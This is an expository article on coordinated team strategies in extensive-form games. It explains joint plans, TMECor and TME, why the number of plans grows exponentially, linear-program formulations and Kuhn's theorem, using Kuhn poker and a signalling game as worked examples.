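# Joint plans in extensive-form games: why their number grows exponentially, and how coordinated strategies are computed without listing them

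## What is a joint plan, and why would a team choose one at random?

In game theory, an extensive-form game is a tree that models a situation in which people act one after another. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each end gives every player a payoff. A team is a group of players who all receive the same payoff. In an adversarial team game, the team faces an adversary whose payoff is the negative of the team's.

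Teammates in these games can agree on anything beforehand but cannot talk once play has begun, and they often hold different private information. Examples include the two defenders in bridge and poker players who secretly collude against a third. *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2018) adds the example of bidders who collude in an auction where talking during the bidding is illegal. Such a team has to agree in advance on a joint plan, which specifies what every member will do in every situation where that member might have to move. A team often does better if it prepares several joint plans and draws one at random just before the game, because the adversary then cannot predict which one it will use. The number of joint plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they cover, so much of the research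 on team games is about finding the best probabilities for this draw without listing every plan.

### Trees, information and memory

Kuhn poker, a running example in *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024), is a two-player game small enough to show the parts of an extensive-form game. Chance moves first, dealing each player one card from a three-card deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Theorists treat chance as an extra player with no interest in the result, who picks moves with fixed, known probabilities. Here, each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks or bets a dollar. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and player 1 must then fold or call. Every path from the root of the tree to an end is one deal followed by one round of betting, and the payoff is the money that changes hands.

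A player who holds the Queen knows that the opponent has the Jack or the King, but not which. The tree has a separate point for each case, and together the two points form an information set, which is a set of points that the player about to move cannot tell apart. Any instruction therefore has to apply to the whole set. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has six information sets, one for each card at the opening and one for each card when facing a bet after a check. Player 2 also has six.

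A player has perfect recall if they never forget what they once observed or did. Formally, for any two points in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same information sets and made the same moves there on the way to each point. Both players in Kuhn poker have perfect recall. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) gives about the smallest game without it, in which one player goes left or right and then moves again without knowing which way they went. This would be odd for one person, but not for two people who each make one of the moves, if the second did not see the first. Neither person has forgotten anything, but the pair lacks perfect recall when treated as a single player, as is usually the case for a team.

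### Plans for one player and plans for a team

A pure plan fixes one action in advance for each of a player's information sets. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, one such plan is to bet with the King, check with the Queen and call if player 2 bets, and check with the Jack and fold if player 2 bets. Strictly, the plan must also include an action for when player 1 has checked with the King and player 2 bets. That action never matters, because a player following this plan never checks with the King. A reduced plan leaves out actions at information sets that the plan itself makes unreachable.

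Players can also randomise as they go. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at every information set, and the player makes an independent random choice at each one they reach. A Kuhn poker player might bet with the Jack one time in three and, independently, call with the Queen half the time.

A joint plan consists of one pure plan for each member of a team. Suppose that one teammate picks A or B, and another, who does not see that choice, picks C or D. The team has four joint plans: AC, AD, BC and BD. If the team wants to play AC half the time and BD the other half, the teammates can toss a coin together before play and choose AC on heads and BD on tails, as Farina and colleagues point out with a similar example. No pair of behavioural strategies can do the same, because the teammates would then randomise independently. If the first plays A with probability p and the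 second plays C with probability q, AD occurs with probability p(1 − q) and BC with probability (1 − p)q. Both are zero only when p and q are both 0 or both 1, and then the team plays the same pair every time.

The jointly tossed coin is a simple case of a coordinated strategy, which is a probability distribution over joint plans. The team draws one plan from it before play. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, pictures the team meeting in secret, writing each joint plan on paper and sealing it in its own envelope. Just before the game, the members pick an envelope according to the agreed odds, and everyone follows the plan inside. They can make the draw without meeting if they look at the same clock and feed the time into the same random number generator, since they will then arrive at the same envelope.

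### A signalling game, worked in full

The value of sharing the draw is easiest to see in a game where one teammate has to tell another something while the adversary listens. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, describe one with two teammates, players 1 and 2, and an adversary, player 3:

1. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it.
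2. Player 1 sends a message, also 0 or 1, which everybody sees.
3. Players 2 and 3 each guess the bit, neither knowing the other's guess.

The team gets +1 if player 2 is right and player 3 is wrong, and −1 otherwise. Player 1 therefore wants to inform player 2 without informing player 3, over a channel that both can read.

A team's strategy is judged by the payoff it can guarantee. The adversary may know the team's probabilities exactly and choose the best reply to them, but does not see the outcome of any random draw. A single fixed joint plan does badly by this standard. If the plan is "tell the truth, and believe the message", player 3 believes the message too, and the team gets −1 every time. The other joint plans do no better, because player 3 can work out what player 2 will guess after each message and make the same guess. Player 2 is then never right when player 3 is wrong.

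Independent randomising improves on this, though not by much. Fix one of the two messages. Let a be the probability that the bit is 0 and player 1 sends this message, and b the probability that the bit is 1 and player 1 sends it. On hearing the message, player 2 guesses 1 with probability q. If player 3 guesses 0, the team wins when the bit is 1 and player 2 says so, which has probability bq. If player 3 guesses 1, the team wins with probability a(1 − q). Player 3 picks whichever is smaller, so the team does best to make them equal by setting q = a/(a + b). It then wins, on this message, with probability

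ab/(a + b), which is at most (a + b)/4.

The bound holds because 4ab never exceeds (a + b)². The two messages have total probability 1, so summing the bound over them shows that the team wins at most a quarter of the time. Its guaranteed payoff is therefore at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. The team reaches that payoff only when a = b for every message sent, which means that the message carries no information and player 2 guesses by tossing a coin. A team that cannot share a random draw does best here by not signalling, since player 3 learns whatever player 2 learns from the message.

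Now suppose the teammates toss a coin together before the game. On heads, player 1 sends the true bit and player 2 guesses what the message says. On tails, player 1 sends the wrong bit and player 2 guesses the opposite of the message. Player 2 is always right. Player 3, who did not see the coin, learns nothing from the message, because a 0 is equally likely to be an honest 0 or a false report of 1. Whatever player 3 does, player 3's guess is right half the time, and the team's expected payoff is 0. No team strategy could guarantee a higher expected payoff, because player 3 can always ignore the message and guess at random, which is wrong only half the time.

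The teammates must share the coin, and player 3 must not see how it lands. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, player 1 still lies half the time and player 2 still inverts half the time, but player 2 sometimes inverts a true message or believes a false one, and the guaranteed payoff falls back to −1/2. If they share a coin and player 3 sees it land, player 3 can decode the message as well as player 2 can, and the team gets −1, less than it would by not signalling. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, use the term "defensive gap" for the loss a team suffers from lacking a joint, hidden source of randomness, which is half a point in the signalling game.

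### TMECor and TME

The values 0 and −1/2 belong to two different solution concepts. Write u for the team's expected payoff and y for a strategy of the adversary. With coordination, the team looks for the distribution μ over joint plans that attains

max over μ of (min over y of u(μ, y)).

A team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation (TMECor) consists of such a μ and an adversary strategy that are best replies to each other. In the signalling game's equilibrium, the team uses its shared coin and player 3 guesses at random. Player 3 would do just as well against the shared coin by believing every message, but that would not be an equilibrium because the team could then win every time by always lying and inverting.

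A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) solves the same maximisation problem, except that the members must randomise independently, so the probability of a joint plan is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The TME's value in the signalling game is −1/2.

Requiring teammates to randomize independently can lower the team's payoff, and it also makes the minimax theorem fail. Under that theorem, a side loses nothing by committing to its odds before the other side does. The theorem holds for coordinated strategies because any average of two of them is also a coordinated strategy: the team can draw which of the two lotteries to use. Averages of independent strategies are in general not independent. Farina shows the effect with a three-player version of matching pennies. The adversary and two teammates each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match and 0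 otherwise. If the teammates commit first, playing heads with independent probabilities p and q, the adversary can limit their expected payoff to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. If the adversary commits first, the team can always get at least 1/2 by turning both pennies to whichever side the adversary favours. A coordinated team can guarantee 1/2 in either order by tossing one coin to choose between two heads and two tails. Farina suggests some care with the word "equilibrium" for a TME, the solution with independent strategies. Computing a TME is also harder in general than computing a TMECor, the coordinated version.

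### Why Nash equilibrium asks too little of a team

The standard solution concept in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. This is a weak requirement for a team. Suppose a two-player team wins only if both members press a button. If neither presses, neither can improve the result by pressing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the team would win if both pressed.

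In a subtler example from the signalling game, player 1 sends a random message, and players 2 and 3 ignore it and guess at random. The team's payoff is −1/2. Player 1 gains nothing by telling the truth while player 2 ignores the message, and player 2 gains nothing by listening while the message is random. So this is a Nash equilibrium, but if player 1 told the truth and player 2 believed it, the team's payoff against the same adversary would rise to 0.

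Carminati and colleagues fix the test by replacing the team with an imaginary coordinator who acts at all the members' information sets. When the coordinator changes strategy, every member's strategy can change at once. The coordinator can choose any distribution over joint plans, and a TMECor is a Nash equilibrium between the coordinator and the adversary. Because these two players have opposite interests, every such equilibrium has the same value, so the team no longer risks settling on a poor one. However, the coordinator knows the bit when choosing player 1's message but has forgotten it when choosing player 2's guess.

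### From one-shot games to game trees

This form of the team problem goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), which studies one-shot games where a team faces one adversary, everyone moves once and simultaneously, and teammates randomise independently. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) restates its main results. The team always has a best choice of independent strategies, and for any such choice the adversary has a reply that completes a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria are exactly those with the highest payoff for the team.

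The last claim holds because in any Nash equilibrium the adversary is playing a best reply to the team. The team's payoff is therefore what its strategies guarantee, which cannot exceed the best guarantee available. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, note that the same arguments carry over to game trees. The foolish-looking equilibrium of the signalling game, at −1/2, is therefore the team's best Nash equilibrium when its members randomise separately.

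Iimura describes von Stengel and Koller's teammates as able to communicate before play but not during it, and concludes that they cannot correlate their strategies. Later researchers assume the same limits on communication but conclude that teammates can correlate their strategies, since people who can talk beforehand can also toss a coin beforehand. The two accounts differ over whether teammates can use the result of a shared random draw during play. It is hard to see what would stop card partners from doing so. An obstacle is easier to imagine in Schulman and Vazirani's biological case, where the team is a species, the players are its genes, and a standard model of evolution treats the frequencies of gene variants as independent across genes.

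In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) measured how much a shared draw can be worth in one-shot games with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their measure, the Price of Uncorrelation, is the payoff that a coordinated team can guarantee divided by the payoff that an independent team can guarantee. With n players, counting the adversary, and m actions each, the ratio can reach m^(n−2) but never exceed it. Matching pennies, with n = 3 and m = 2, reaches the limit of 2, since a coordinated team can guarantee 1/2 and an independent team only 1/4. With nine teammates and two actions each, the limit is 256. They also found that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the team-maxmin equilibrium, even with only two teammates.

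Celli and Gatti then extended the problem to extensive-form games, in what they describe as the first computational study of teams in that setting. They separated three cases by when team members can communicate: before and during play, before play only, and never. For the second case, they defined a correlation device that draws a reduced joint plan and gives each member their part before the first move, and they named the resulting equilibrium TMECor. More communication never lowers the team's value, and the loss from having no shared draw can be very large. In a tree version of matching pennies with more teammates, the coordinated value divided by the independent value is a quarter of the number of endings in the tree.

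These are worst cases, built to make coordination matter. In experiments on randomly generated games, Celli and Gatti found that teams lost extremely little by not communicating during play. But random trees may be a poor guide to bridge or poker, whose rules make private information matter.

Farina and colleagues later changed the word "correlation" to "coordination" while keeping the acronym. In the older theory of correlated play, a device recommends moves to players with different interests, so each player must have a reason to obey. Teammates share one payoff and need no such incentive, so the team can choose any distribution over its joint plans.

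## How fast does the number of joint plans grow, and what does that do to a direct calculation?

A coordinated strategy assigns a probability to every joint plan, so the obvious way to find the best strategy is to list the joint plans and solve for their probabilities. This works for the signalling game, where the team has 16 joint plans. In three-player Kuhn poker with a twelve-card deck, the game tree has only 33,001 nodes, but a team of two has about 2.8 × 10^23 joint plans, which is too many to list.

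### Counting one player's plans

In an unreduced plan, any action at one information set can be combined with any action at another, so a player's number of unreduced plans is the product of the numbers of actions at that player's information sets. In two-player Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and therefore 2^6 = 64 unreduced plans.

With each card, player 1 can bet, which leaves nothing more to decide, or check and then either fold or call if player 2 bets. That makes 1 + 2 = 3 possibilities per card, and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 reduced plans for the three cards. Player 2 never acts twice in a hand, so the reduction removes none of player 2's 64 plans.

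The same reasoning works for any player with perfect recall. Let N(I) be the number of ways to plan from information set I onwards. Then

N(I) = Σ over actions a at I of ( Π over I′ of N(I′) ),

where I′ runs over the player's own information sets that may come next after action a. An action with nothing after it counts as 1. The player's total is the product of N(I) over all the information sets where the player might make a first move. The counts add over actions because the player will take only one of them. They multiply over the information sets that may follow because the player does not control which of them will occur and has to prepare for all of them.

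Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, use a weighted form of this recursion in a learning algorithm for single players. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the number of plans in one pass through the player's information sets, even when there are too many plans to list.

### Why a small tree can have so many plans

The number of plans can grow much faster than the tree because a plan combines choices for situations that cannot both happen. The number of possible combinations is the product of the numbers of choices in those situations, while the tree puts the situations on separate branches and grows only by the sum of the branches' sizes.

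An example in *XDO* (2021), a paper about solving large two-player games, shows both effects in a very shallow tree. Player 1 picks one of two games of rock-paper-scissors and makes a move in it. Player 2 sees which game it is, but not the move, and replies. Player 1 has 3 + 3 = 6 reduced plans, since each plan needs a move only for the game it picks. Player 2 has 3 × 3 = 9, since each plan needs a move for both games. With k games, the tree is still three moves deep and has 13k + 1 nodes, while player 1 has 3k plans and player 2 has 3^k. For k = 20, that is 261 nodes, 60 plans for player 1 and about 3.5 billion for player 2.

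A player who sees every move can have more plans than one who sees none of the opponent's moves, so hidden information does not by itself explain the growth. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which describes a software package for solving games, gives a small example. Player 1 has four moves at the start and two more at a later information set, and learns nothing about what player 2 does. Player 2 sees every move and has four information sets with two moves each. Player 2 therefore has 2^4 = 16 pure plans, while player 1 has 4 × 2 = 8. Because player 1 remembers the opening move, only one of the four opening moves can lead to the later information set, which leaves player 1 with 3 + 2 = 5 reduced plans. When a player observes nothing about the other players' moves, each reduced plan is one complete sequence of that player's own moves, so the plans are counted by adding rather than multiplying.

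The count also stays small if the player observes only a little. Suppose the player has at most A actions at any information set, and no single plan leaves more than m information sets reachable. Farina and colleagues show in the same 2022 paper that the player then has at most A^(m+1) reduced plans. This bound grows exponentially with m, which is large when a player may receive many different pieces of information and must be ready for each.

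The number of joint plans is the product of the numbers of plans available to each team member. Zhang, An and Černý (2020), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, define the team's set of pure strategies as the corresponding product of the members' sets. This causes no difficulty in one-shot team games, such as those of von Stengel and Koller, because everyone moves every time and the payoff table already has an entry for each joint plan. The difficulty arises when different members act on different branches. If chance picks one of 30 teammates, who then chooses between two actions, the tree has 60 branches below the teammates' decisions. Each teammate has only two plans, but the team has 2^30 joint plans, or about a billion.

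Real games can have far more plans than this. *Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) models one batter against one pitcher for up to six rounds of pitching, and estimates that each has on the order of 32^6 information sets, or about a billion. With two actions at each, the batter has on the order of 2^(32^6) unreduced plans, a number with more than 300 million digits. The paper rules out a direct calculation because a linear program takes time polynomial in the size of its input, and here the input is exponential in the size of the tree.

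### Three-player Kuhn poker

Three-player Kuhn poker is a standard test case for team games, and it is small enough to count the joint plans by hand. The deck has r cards of different ranks, and each player gets one. Starting with player 1, the players take turns checking or betting until somebody bets or all three have checked. After a bet, the other two fold or call in turn, and the hand ends. Players 1 and 2 form the team, and player 3 is the adversary.

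For each card they might hold, the players have the following reduced plans:

- Player 1 can bet, which settles everything, or check. After a check, player 1 needs an answer for three situations: player 2 bets and player 3 folds, player 2 bets and player 3 calls, or player 2 checks and player 3 bets. That makes 1 + 2^3 = 9 plans.
- Player 2 needs an answer to an opening bet, which gives two possibilities. If player 1 checks, player 2 can bet, or check and prepare for a bet by player 3. In that last case player 2 needs one answer if player 1 folds and another if player 1 calls. That makes 2 × (1 + 2^2) = 10 plans.
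- Player 3 has four situations to prepare for, and none of them comes after a move of player 3's own. That makes 2^4 = 16 plans.

Any pair of teammates' plans for one card can be combined with any pair for another, so the team has (9 × 10)^r = 90^r joint plans. Without the reduction, it would have 256^r.

The tree is much smaller. There are r(r − 1)(r − 2) ways to deal the cards, and each deal leads to 12 decision points and 13 endings. With the root, that makes 25r(r − 1)(r − 2) + 1 nodes.

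| Ranks (r) | Nodes in the tree | Team's information sets | Joint plans (90^r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151 | 24 | 729,000 |
| 4 | 601 | 32 | 6.6 × 10^7 |
| 6 | 3,001 | 48 | 5.3 × 10^11 |
| 8 | 8,401 | 64 | 4.3 × 10^15 |
| 12 | 33,001 | 96 | 2.8 × 10^23 |

The numbers of nodes and information sets match those that Carminati and colleagues report for their test games. They do not report numbers of plans, so the last column comes from the counting rules above.

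Each extra rank gives the team eight more information sets and multiplies its joint plans by 90, so the number of joint plans grows exponentially in the number of information sets. In the rock-paper-scissors example the growth is also exponential in the size of the tree, but in Kuhn poker it is slower than that, although authors often describe the growth as exponential in tree size. The Kuhn poker tree grows roughly as the cube of r, because one information set covers many deals, so the number of joint plans is exponential only in the cube root of the number of nodes. This is still faster than any fixed power of the tree's size.

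### The direct linear program

A linear program is the problem of finding the numbers that maximize a weighted sum, subject to constraints on other weighted sums. People often picture it as a table with a column for each unknown and a row for each constraint. Celli and Gatti write the search for a TMECor as a linear program.

Their program has one unknown, μ(p), for the probability of each joint plan p. It describes the adversary more economically, by sequences. A sequence is the list of moves that the adversary makes on the way to some point in the tree. With perfect recall, the last move identifies the whole list, so there is one sequence for each action at each adversary information set, plus an empty one for having made no move. (Why a single player can use sequences and a team cannot is the subject of the next section.)

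For a sequence q and a joint plan p, let U(q, p) be the sum of the team's payoffs at the endings that q and p reach together, each weighted by the probability of the chance moves leading to it. Celli and Gatti's games have no chance moves, so each pair leads to at most one ending. Zhang and colleagues give the weighted sum that card games need.

The program also has an unknown v(I) for each adversary information set I, and one more, v(∅), for the game as a whole. It is:

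maximise v(∅), subject to

1. v(∅) ≤ Σ v(I′) + Σ U(∅, p) μ(p), where I′ runs over the information sets at which the adversary may make a first move;
2. v(I) ≤ Σ v(I′) + Σ U(Ia, p) μ(p), for every adversary information set I and action a, where Ia is the sequence ending in that action and I′ runs over the adversary's information sets that may come next;
3. Σ μ(p) = 1, with no μ(p) negative.

The sums involving μ run over all joint plans. The unknown v(I) is the share of the team's expected payoff that comes from play passing through I, if the adversary plays as well as possible from there on. Each action at I has a constraint of type 2, so v(I) is at most what the team gets after the action that is worst for the team. The adversary would take that action, so v(∅) is the payoff the team can guarantee.

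Constraints 1 and 2 make one row for each adversary sequence, and constraint 3 adds one more. In Kuhn poker player 3 has 8r + 1 sequences, where r is the number of ranks, so the program has 8r + 2 rows. With three ranks, it has 26 rows, 729,000 joint-plan columns and about 17.5 million payoffs, which an ordinary computer can handle. With four ranks there are 2.1 billion payoffs, which take up 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each. With six ranks they take up about 200 terabytes. Nearly all of this growth comes from the columns, since the number of rows only rises from 26 to 50 between three and six ranks.

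Some columns are identical, and Celli and Gatti keep only one of each. For instance, if player 2 never bets after a check, player 1's planned response to that bet makes no difference. The program therefore needs at most 90^r columns. Working through the cases for three ranks leaves 17,080 distinct columns out of 729,000, but removing duplicates does not change the rate of growth. The teammates' plans for six ranks can be fixed so that, whatever cards the teammates hold, every situation their own plans allow can come up. Different plans for the remaining ranks then always lead to different results, so there are at least 90^(r−6) distinct columns.

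A fully direct calculation would also list the plans of the adversary, player 3. With three ranks, player 3 has 16^3 = 4,096 plans but only 25 sequences. Celli and Gatti tried the fully direct calculation on random three-player games with two actions at every decision. On games six moves deep, which have at most 64 endings, it did not finish within an hour and needed from about 20 to more than 70 gigabytes of memory.

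### The signalling game as a program with sixteen columns

In the signalling game from the last section, player 1 sees a bit and sends a public message, and players 2 and 3 then guess the bit. Player 1 has two information sets, one for each bit, and player 2 has two, one for each message. With two actions at each, both have four plans, so there are 16 joint plans. Player 3 has four non-empty sequences: guess 0 or 1 after message 0, and guess 0 or 1 after message 1. The program is to maximise v(∅) subject to

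- v(∅) ≤ v(0) + v(1);
- v(0) ≤ Σ U(00, p) μ(p) and v(0) ≤ Σ U(01, p) μ(p);
- v(1) ≤ Σ U(10, p) μ(p) and v(1) ≤ Σ U(11, p) μ(p);
- Σ μ(p) = 1, with no μ(p) negative.

The two digits stand for the message and player 3's guess, in that order. The table gives the payoffs U for every joint plan. Each of the last four lines covers two joint plans, because player 2's answer to a message that player 1 never sends does not affect the payoffs.

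| Player 1 sends | Player 2 guesses | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true bit | what the message says | −½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| the true bit | the opposite | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| the true bit | always 0 | −½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| the true bit | always 1 | −½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| the wrong bit | what the message says | −½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| the wrong bit | the opposite | ½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
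| the wrong bit | always 0 | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| the wrong bit | always 1 | ½ | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| always 0 | 0 after message 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always 0 | 1 after message 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| always 1 | 0 after message 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 after message 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose player 3 tosses a coin for each guess. A joint plan then earns, on average, half the sum of its four payoffs. That sum is zero only for the two plans that the team chose between with its shared coin. All the others lose on average, so the team must use only those two plans to guarantee its best payoff, 0.

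The team must also use the two plans equally often. If it tells the truth with probability α, then v(0) and v(1) are both −|α − ½|, and the guaranteed payoff is −|2α − 1|. This is 0 only when α is ½. The shared coin toss is therefore the team's only optimal strategy, and it gives 14 of the 16 joint plans probability zero.

### How few joint plans the team needs

Similarly, every game of this kind has an optimal strategy that uses only a few joint plans, however many there are.

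To see why, suppose a coordinated strategy uses more joint plans than the program has rows. Each of these plans has a column of numbers, one for each row: its payoffs against the adversary's sequences, and a 1 in the row for total probability. Because there are more columns than rows, some combination of the columns, with coefficients that are not all zero, adds up to zero in every row. The team can therefore change the plans' probabilities in proportion to those coefficients without changing the total probability or its payoff against any adversary sequence. Some of the coefficients must be negative, because they add up to zero, so if the team shifts the probabilities far enough, some plan's probability falls to zero. The team can drop that plan and repeat the process until it uses no more plans than there are rows.

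In Kuhn poker with three ranks, therefore, at most 26 of the 729,000 joint plans need a positive probability. With twelve ranks, at most 98 of the 2.8 × 10^23 joint plans do.

Celli and Gatti derive a slightly lower limit from the theory of linear programming. If a program of this kind has a solution, it has a "basic" one, in which at most as many unknowns may differ from zero as there are rows. They point out that v(∅) can always be one of these unknowns, which leaves at most 25 for joint plans. The other values v(I) can all be included too. With three ranks, player 3 has 12 information sets, so together with v(∅) there are 13 values among the 26 unknowns, and the limit falls to 13 joint plans. In the signalling game the program has six rows and three values, so the limit is three joint plans, and the team needs two.

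In practice a team may need even less variety. In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020) calculated what a team can guarantee when it draws from only one, two or three strategy pairs. In Kuhn poker with twelve ranks and player 3 as the adversary, the team could guarantee −0.0227 with one pair, −0.0153 with two and −0.0141 with three, and the best possible payoff is −0.0140. These pairs are richer than joint plans, since one teammate follows a fixed plan while the other may randomise independently. Three pairs may therefore represent many joint plans, but people could still learn a strategy made from them.

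If the team knew which 13 joint plans to use in three-rank Kuhn poker, a tiny linear program would quickly give their probabilities. But there are about 10^66 ways to choose 13 plans from 729,000. Celli and Gatti conclude that the problem is hard only because the team has to guess which plans to play.

A search that starts with a few plans and adds others as they prove useful (covered in a later section) can still end up including most of the plans. In the example with two games of rock-paper-scissors, player 2 needs only three of the nine plans, the ones that play the same move in both games, and chooses among them at random. Yet *XDO* reports 150 runs of a standard method of this type, and in 122 of them the method added all nine plans.

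A short answer is also hard to verify. In the signalling game, the proof was to fix player 3's strategy and check that none of the 16 joint plans earned more than 0 against it. For Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, the same proof would have to show that none of the 2.8 × 10^23 joint plans earns more against a fixed strategy of player 3 than the team's existing answer.

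## Why can a single player avoid the growth, and why can a team not do the same?

In three-rank Kuhn poker, the linear program of the last section needed 729,000 columns for the team's joint plans but only 25 rows for the sequences of the adversary, player 3. Player 3 has 4,096 plans, but the program did not need to list them because a player with perfect recall loses nothing by randomising separately at each information set. Each teammate also has perfect recall and as many sequences as player 3, so the difficulty arises only when someone has to choose for both teammates at once.

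### Kuhn's theorem

This shortcut works because of a theorem that Harold Kuhn proved in the early 1950s. If a player has perfect recall, then for any probability distribution over that player's pure plans, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches every point of the tree with the same probability as the distribution does, whatever the other players do.

A distribution over plans can contain two kinds of link between decisions. The first is between decisions that can never occur in the same hand. Player 3 might toss one coin for both cards and, on heads, call with the Queen and bet with the Jack, or might toss a separate coin for each card. Nobody could tell the difference, because player 3 holds only one card per hand. A behavioural strategy therefore loses nothing by dropping links of this kind.

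The other kind links decisions that a player makes one after the other, and these links do matter. Suppose player 1 in two-player Kuhn poker holds the Jack and plans to bet with probability 1/3, to check and then fold to a bet with probability 1/2, and to check and then call with probability 1/6. A behavioural strategy can reproduce this plan by checking with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and, when facing a bet, calling with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The probability of checking and then calling is still 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. This works because player 1 remembers having checked, so the probability of calling can be conditional on the check.

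The general proof works the same way. For a distribution μ over plans and a sequence s of the player's own moves, let x(s) be the total probability of the plans that prescribe every move in s. Write s(I) for the sequence that leads to information set I, and Ia for the same sequence extended by action a. At I, the behavioural strategy plays a with probability

x(Ia) / x(s(I)).

If x(s(I)) is zero, the player never reaches I, and the move probabilities there can be anything. Along a path through the tree, the denominator of each fraction cancels the numerator of the one before it, so the product of the player's move probabilities is x(s) for the whole sequence s. Chance and the other players move with the same probabilities as before, so the probability of reaching each point of the tree doesn't change.

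The proof needs perfect recall only where the formula divides by x(s(I)), because s(I) is well defined only if the player has made the same sequence of moves before reaching every point in I.

Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation research memorandum, proved that the theorem fails whenever a player lacks perfect recall. In that case, two points in some information set have different histories of the player's own moves. One plan can reach the first point and play C there, while another avoids the first point, reaches the second and plays D. An equal mixture of the two plans produces each of these results half the time. A behavioural strategy that produces each of them some of the time must sometimes reach the first point and sometimes play D at the information set. It will therefore sometimes play D at the first point, which the mixture never does.

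One reason Thompson gave for studying behavioural strategies was that a "player" might be a team whose members could neither agree on a common strategy between plays nor communicate adequately during a play.

### One number for each sequence

Behavioural strategies are short to write down, but their probabilities are hard to use as unknowns. If player 1 checks with probability c and later calls with probability d, the expected payoff contains the product cd, and a linear program cannot handle products of unknowns. In the lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel changes variables so that the unknowns are the numbers x(s), one for each sequence. A single unknown then replaces the product cd. This description of a strategy is called the sequence form.

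The numbers cannot be chosen freely. They must not be negative, and they must satisfy

- x(∅) = 1, for the empty sequence;
- x(s(I)) = Σ x(Ia), for every information set I, where the sum runs over the actions a at I.

These are flow constraints, in which one unit of probability starts at the empty sequence and divides among the actions at each information set. Any numbers that satisfy them come from some behavioural strategy, which the player recovers by dividing x(Ia) by x(s(I)).

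Probability divides only where the player chooses. Farina shows this with a tree for one player alone, made of decision points, where the player acts, and observation points, where the player learns something. In three-player Kuhn poker, player 1 may check and then have to respond in any of three situations. In each situation, the fold and call probabilities must add up to the full x(check), not to a third of it, because the other players determine which situation arises and player 1 needs a complete response to each. The count of plans in the last section followed the same tree, adding over actions and multiplying over observations. The size of the sequence form is found by adding over both, so it stays small.

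In the three-rank game, each of player 3's 24 non-empty sequences is a single move long, so the probabilities of the two actions at each of the 12 information sets must add up to 1. Player 3's whole strategy is therefore given by 12 numbers between 0 and 1, or one point in a 12-dimensional cube. The cube's 2^12 = 4,096 corners are the pure plans, but the cube can be described without listing them.

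### A linear program the size of the tree

Now take a two-player game in which both players have perfect recall and opposite interests. Let x describe player 1's strategy and y describe player 2's. The play reaches a given ending with probability equal to the chance probability times one entry of x and one entry of y. For a sequence s of player 1 and a sequence q of player 2, let U(q, s) be the sum of player 1's payoffs at the endings that the two sequences reach together, weighted by chance. Player 1's expected payoff is then

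Σ U(q, s) x(s) y(q), over all pairs of sequences.

If x is fixed, this is a weighted sum of the entries of y, so player 2's best reply is the solution of a linear program with flow constraints. Every linear program has a dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. If the original has an optimal solution, so does the dual, and their optimal values are equal. Von Stengel replaces the best-reply program with its dual and then lets x vary too, which keeps the program linear. The result is Celli and Gatti's program from the last section, with player 1 replacing the team and player 2 replacing the adversary. The probabilities x(s) of player 1's sequences replace the probabilities μ(p) of joint plans, and the flow constraints on x replace the requirement that the μ(p) add up to 1.

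In two-player Kuhn poker, each player has 13 sequences, including the empty one. The program has 13 unknowns for player 1's sequences and seven for the values v, with 13 inequalities and seven equations. It uses 30 nonzero payoffs, one for each ending of the tree, whereas a table of reduced plans would contain 27 × 64 = 1,728 payoffs. The gap widens quickly in larger games, because the number of reduced plans can grow exponentially while a player never has more sequences than the tree has nodes.

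According to Carminati and colleagues, Romanovskii first noted the sequence form in 1962, and von Stengel later rediscovered it. In between, Koller and Megiddo (1992), in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, gave an algorithm for games with perfect recall that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They used sequences for one player but kept pure plans for the other, which could leave exponentially many constraints, and the algorithm checked these only as needed. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, replaced all pure plans with sequences, which reduced the description to linear size.

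### What the coordinator forgets

The same method does not work for a team if we hand all its information sets to one coordinator and write down the coordinator's sequences. The signalling game, in which player 3 can read player 1's message to player 2, shows why.

When player 2 has heard message 0, the coordinator is at an information set with two points. At one, the bit is 0 and the coordinator, acting as player 1, sent a true message. At the other, the bit is 1 and the message was false. The coordinator's earlier moves differ between the two points, so there is no single sequence s(I), and the fraction in Kuhn's proof has no single denominator.

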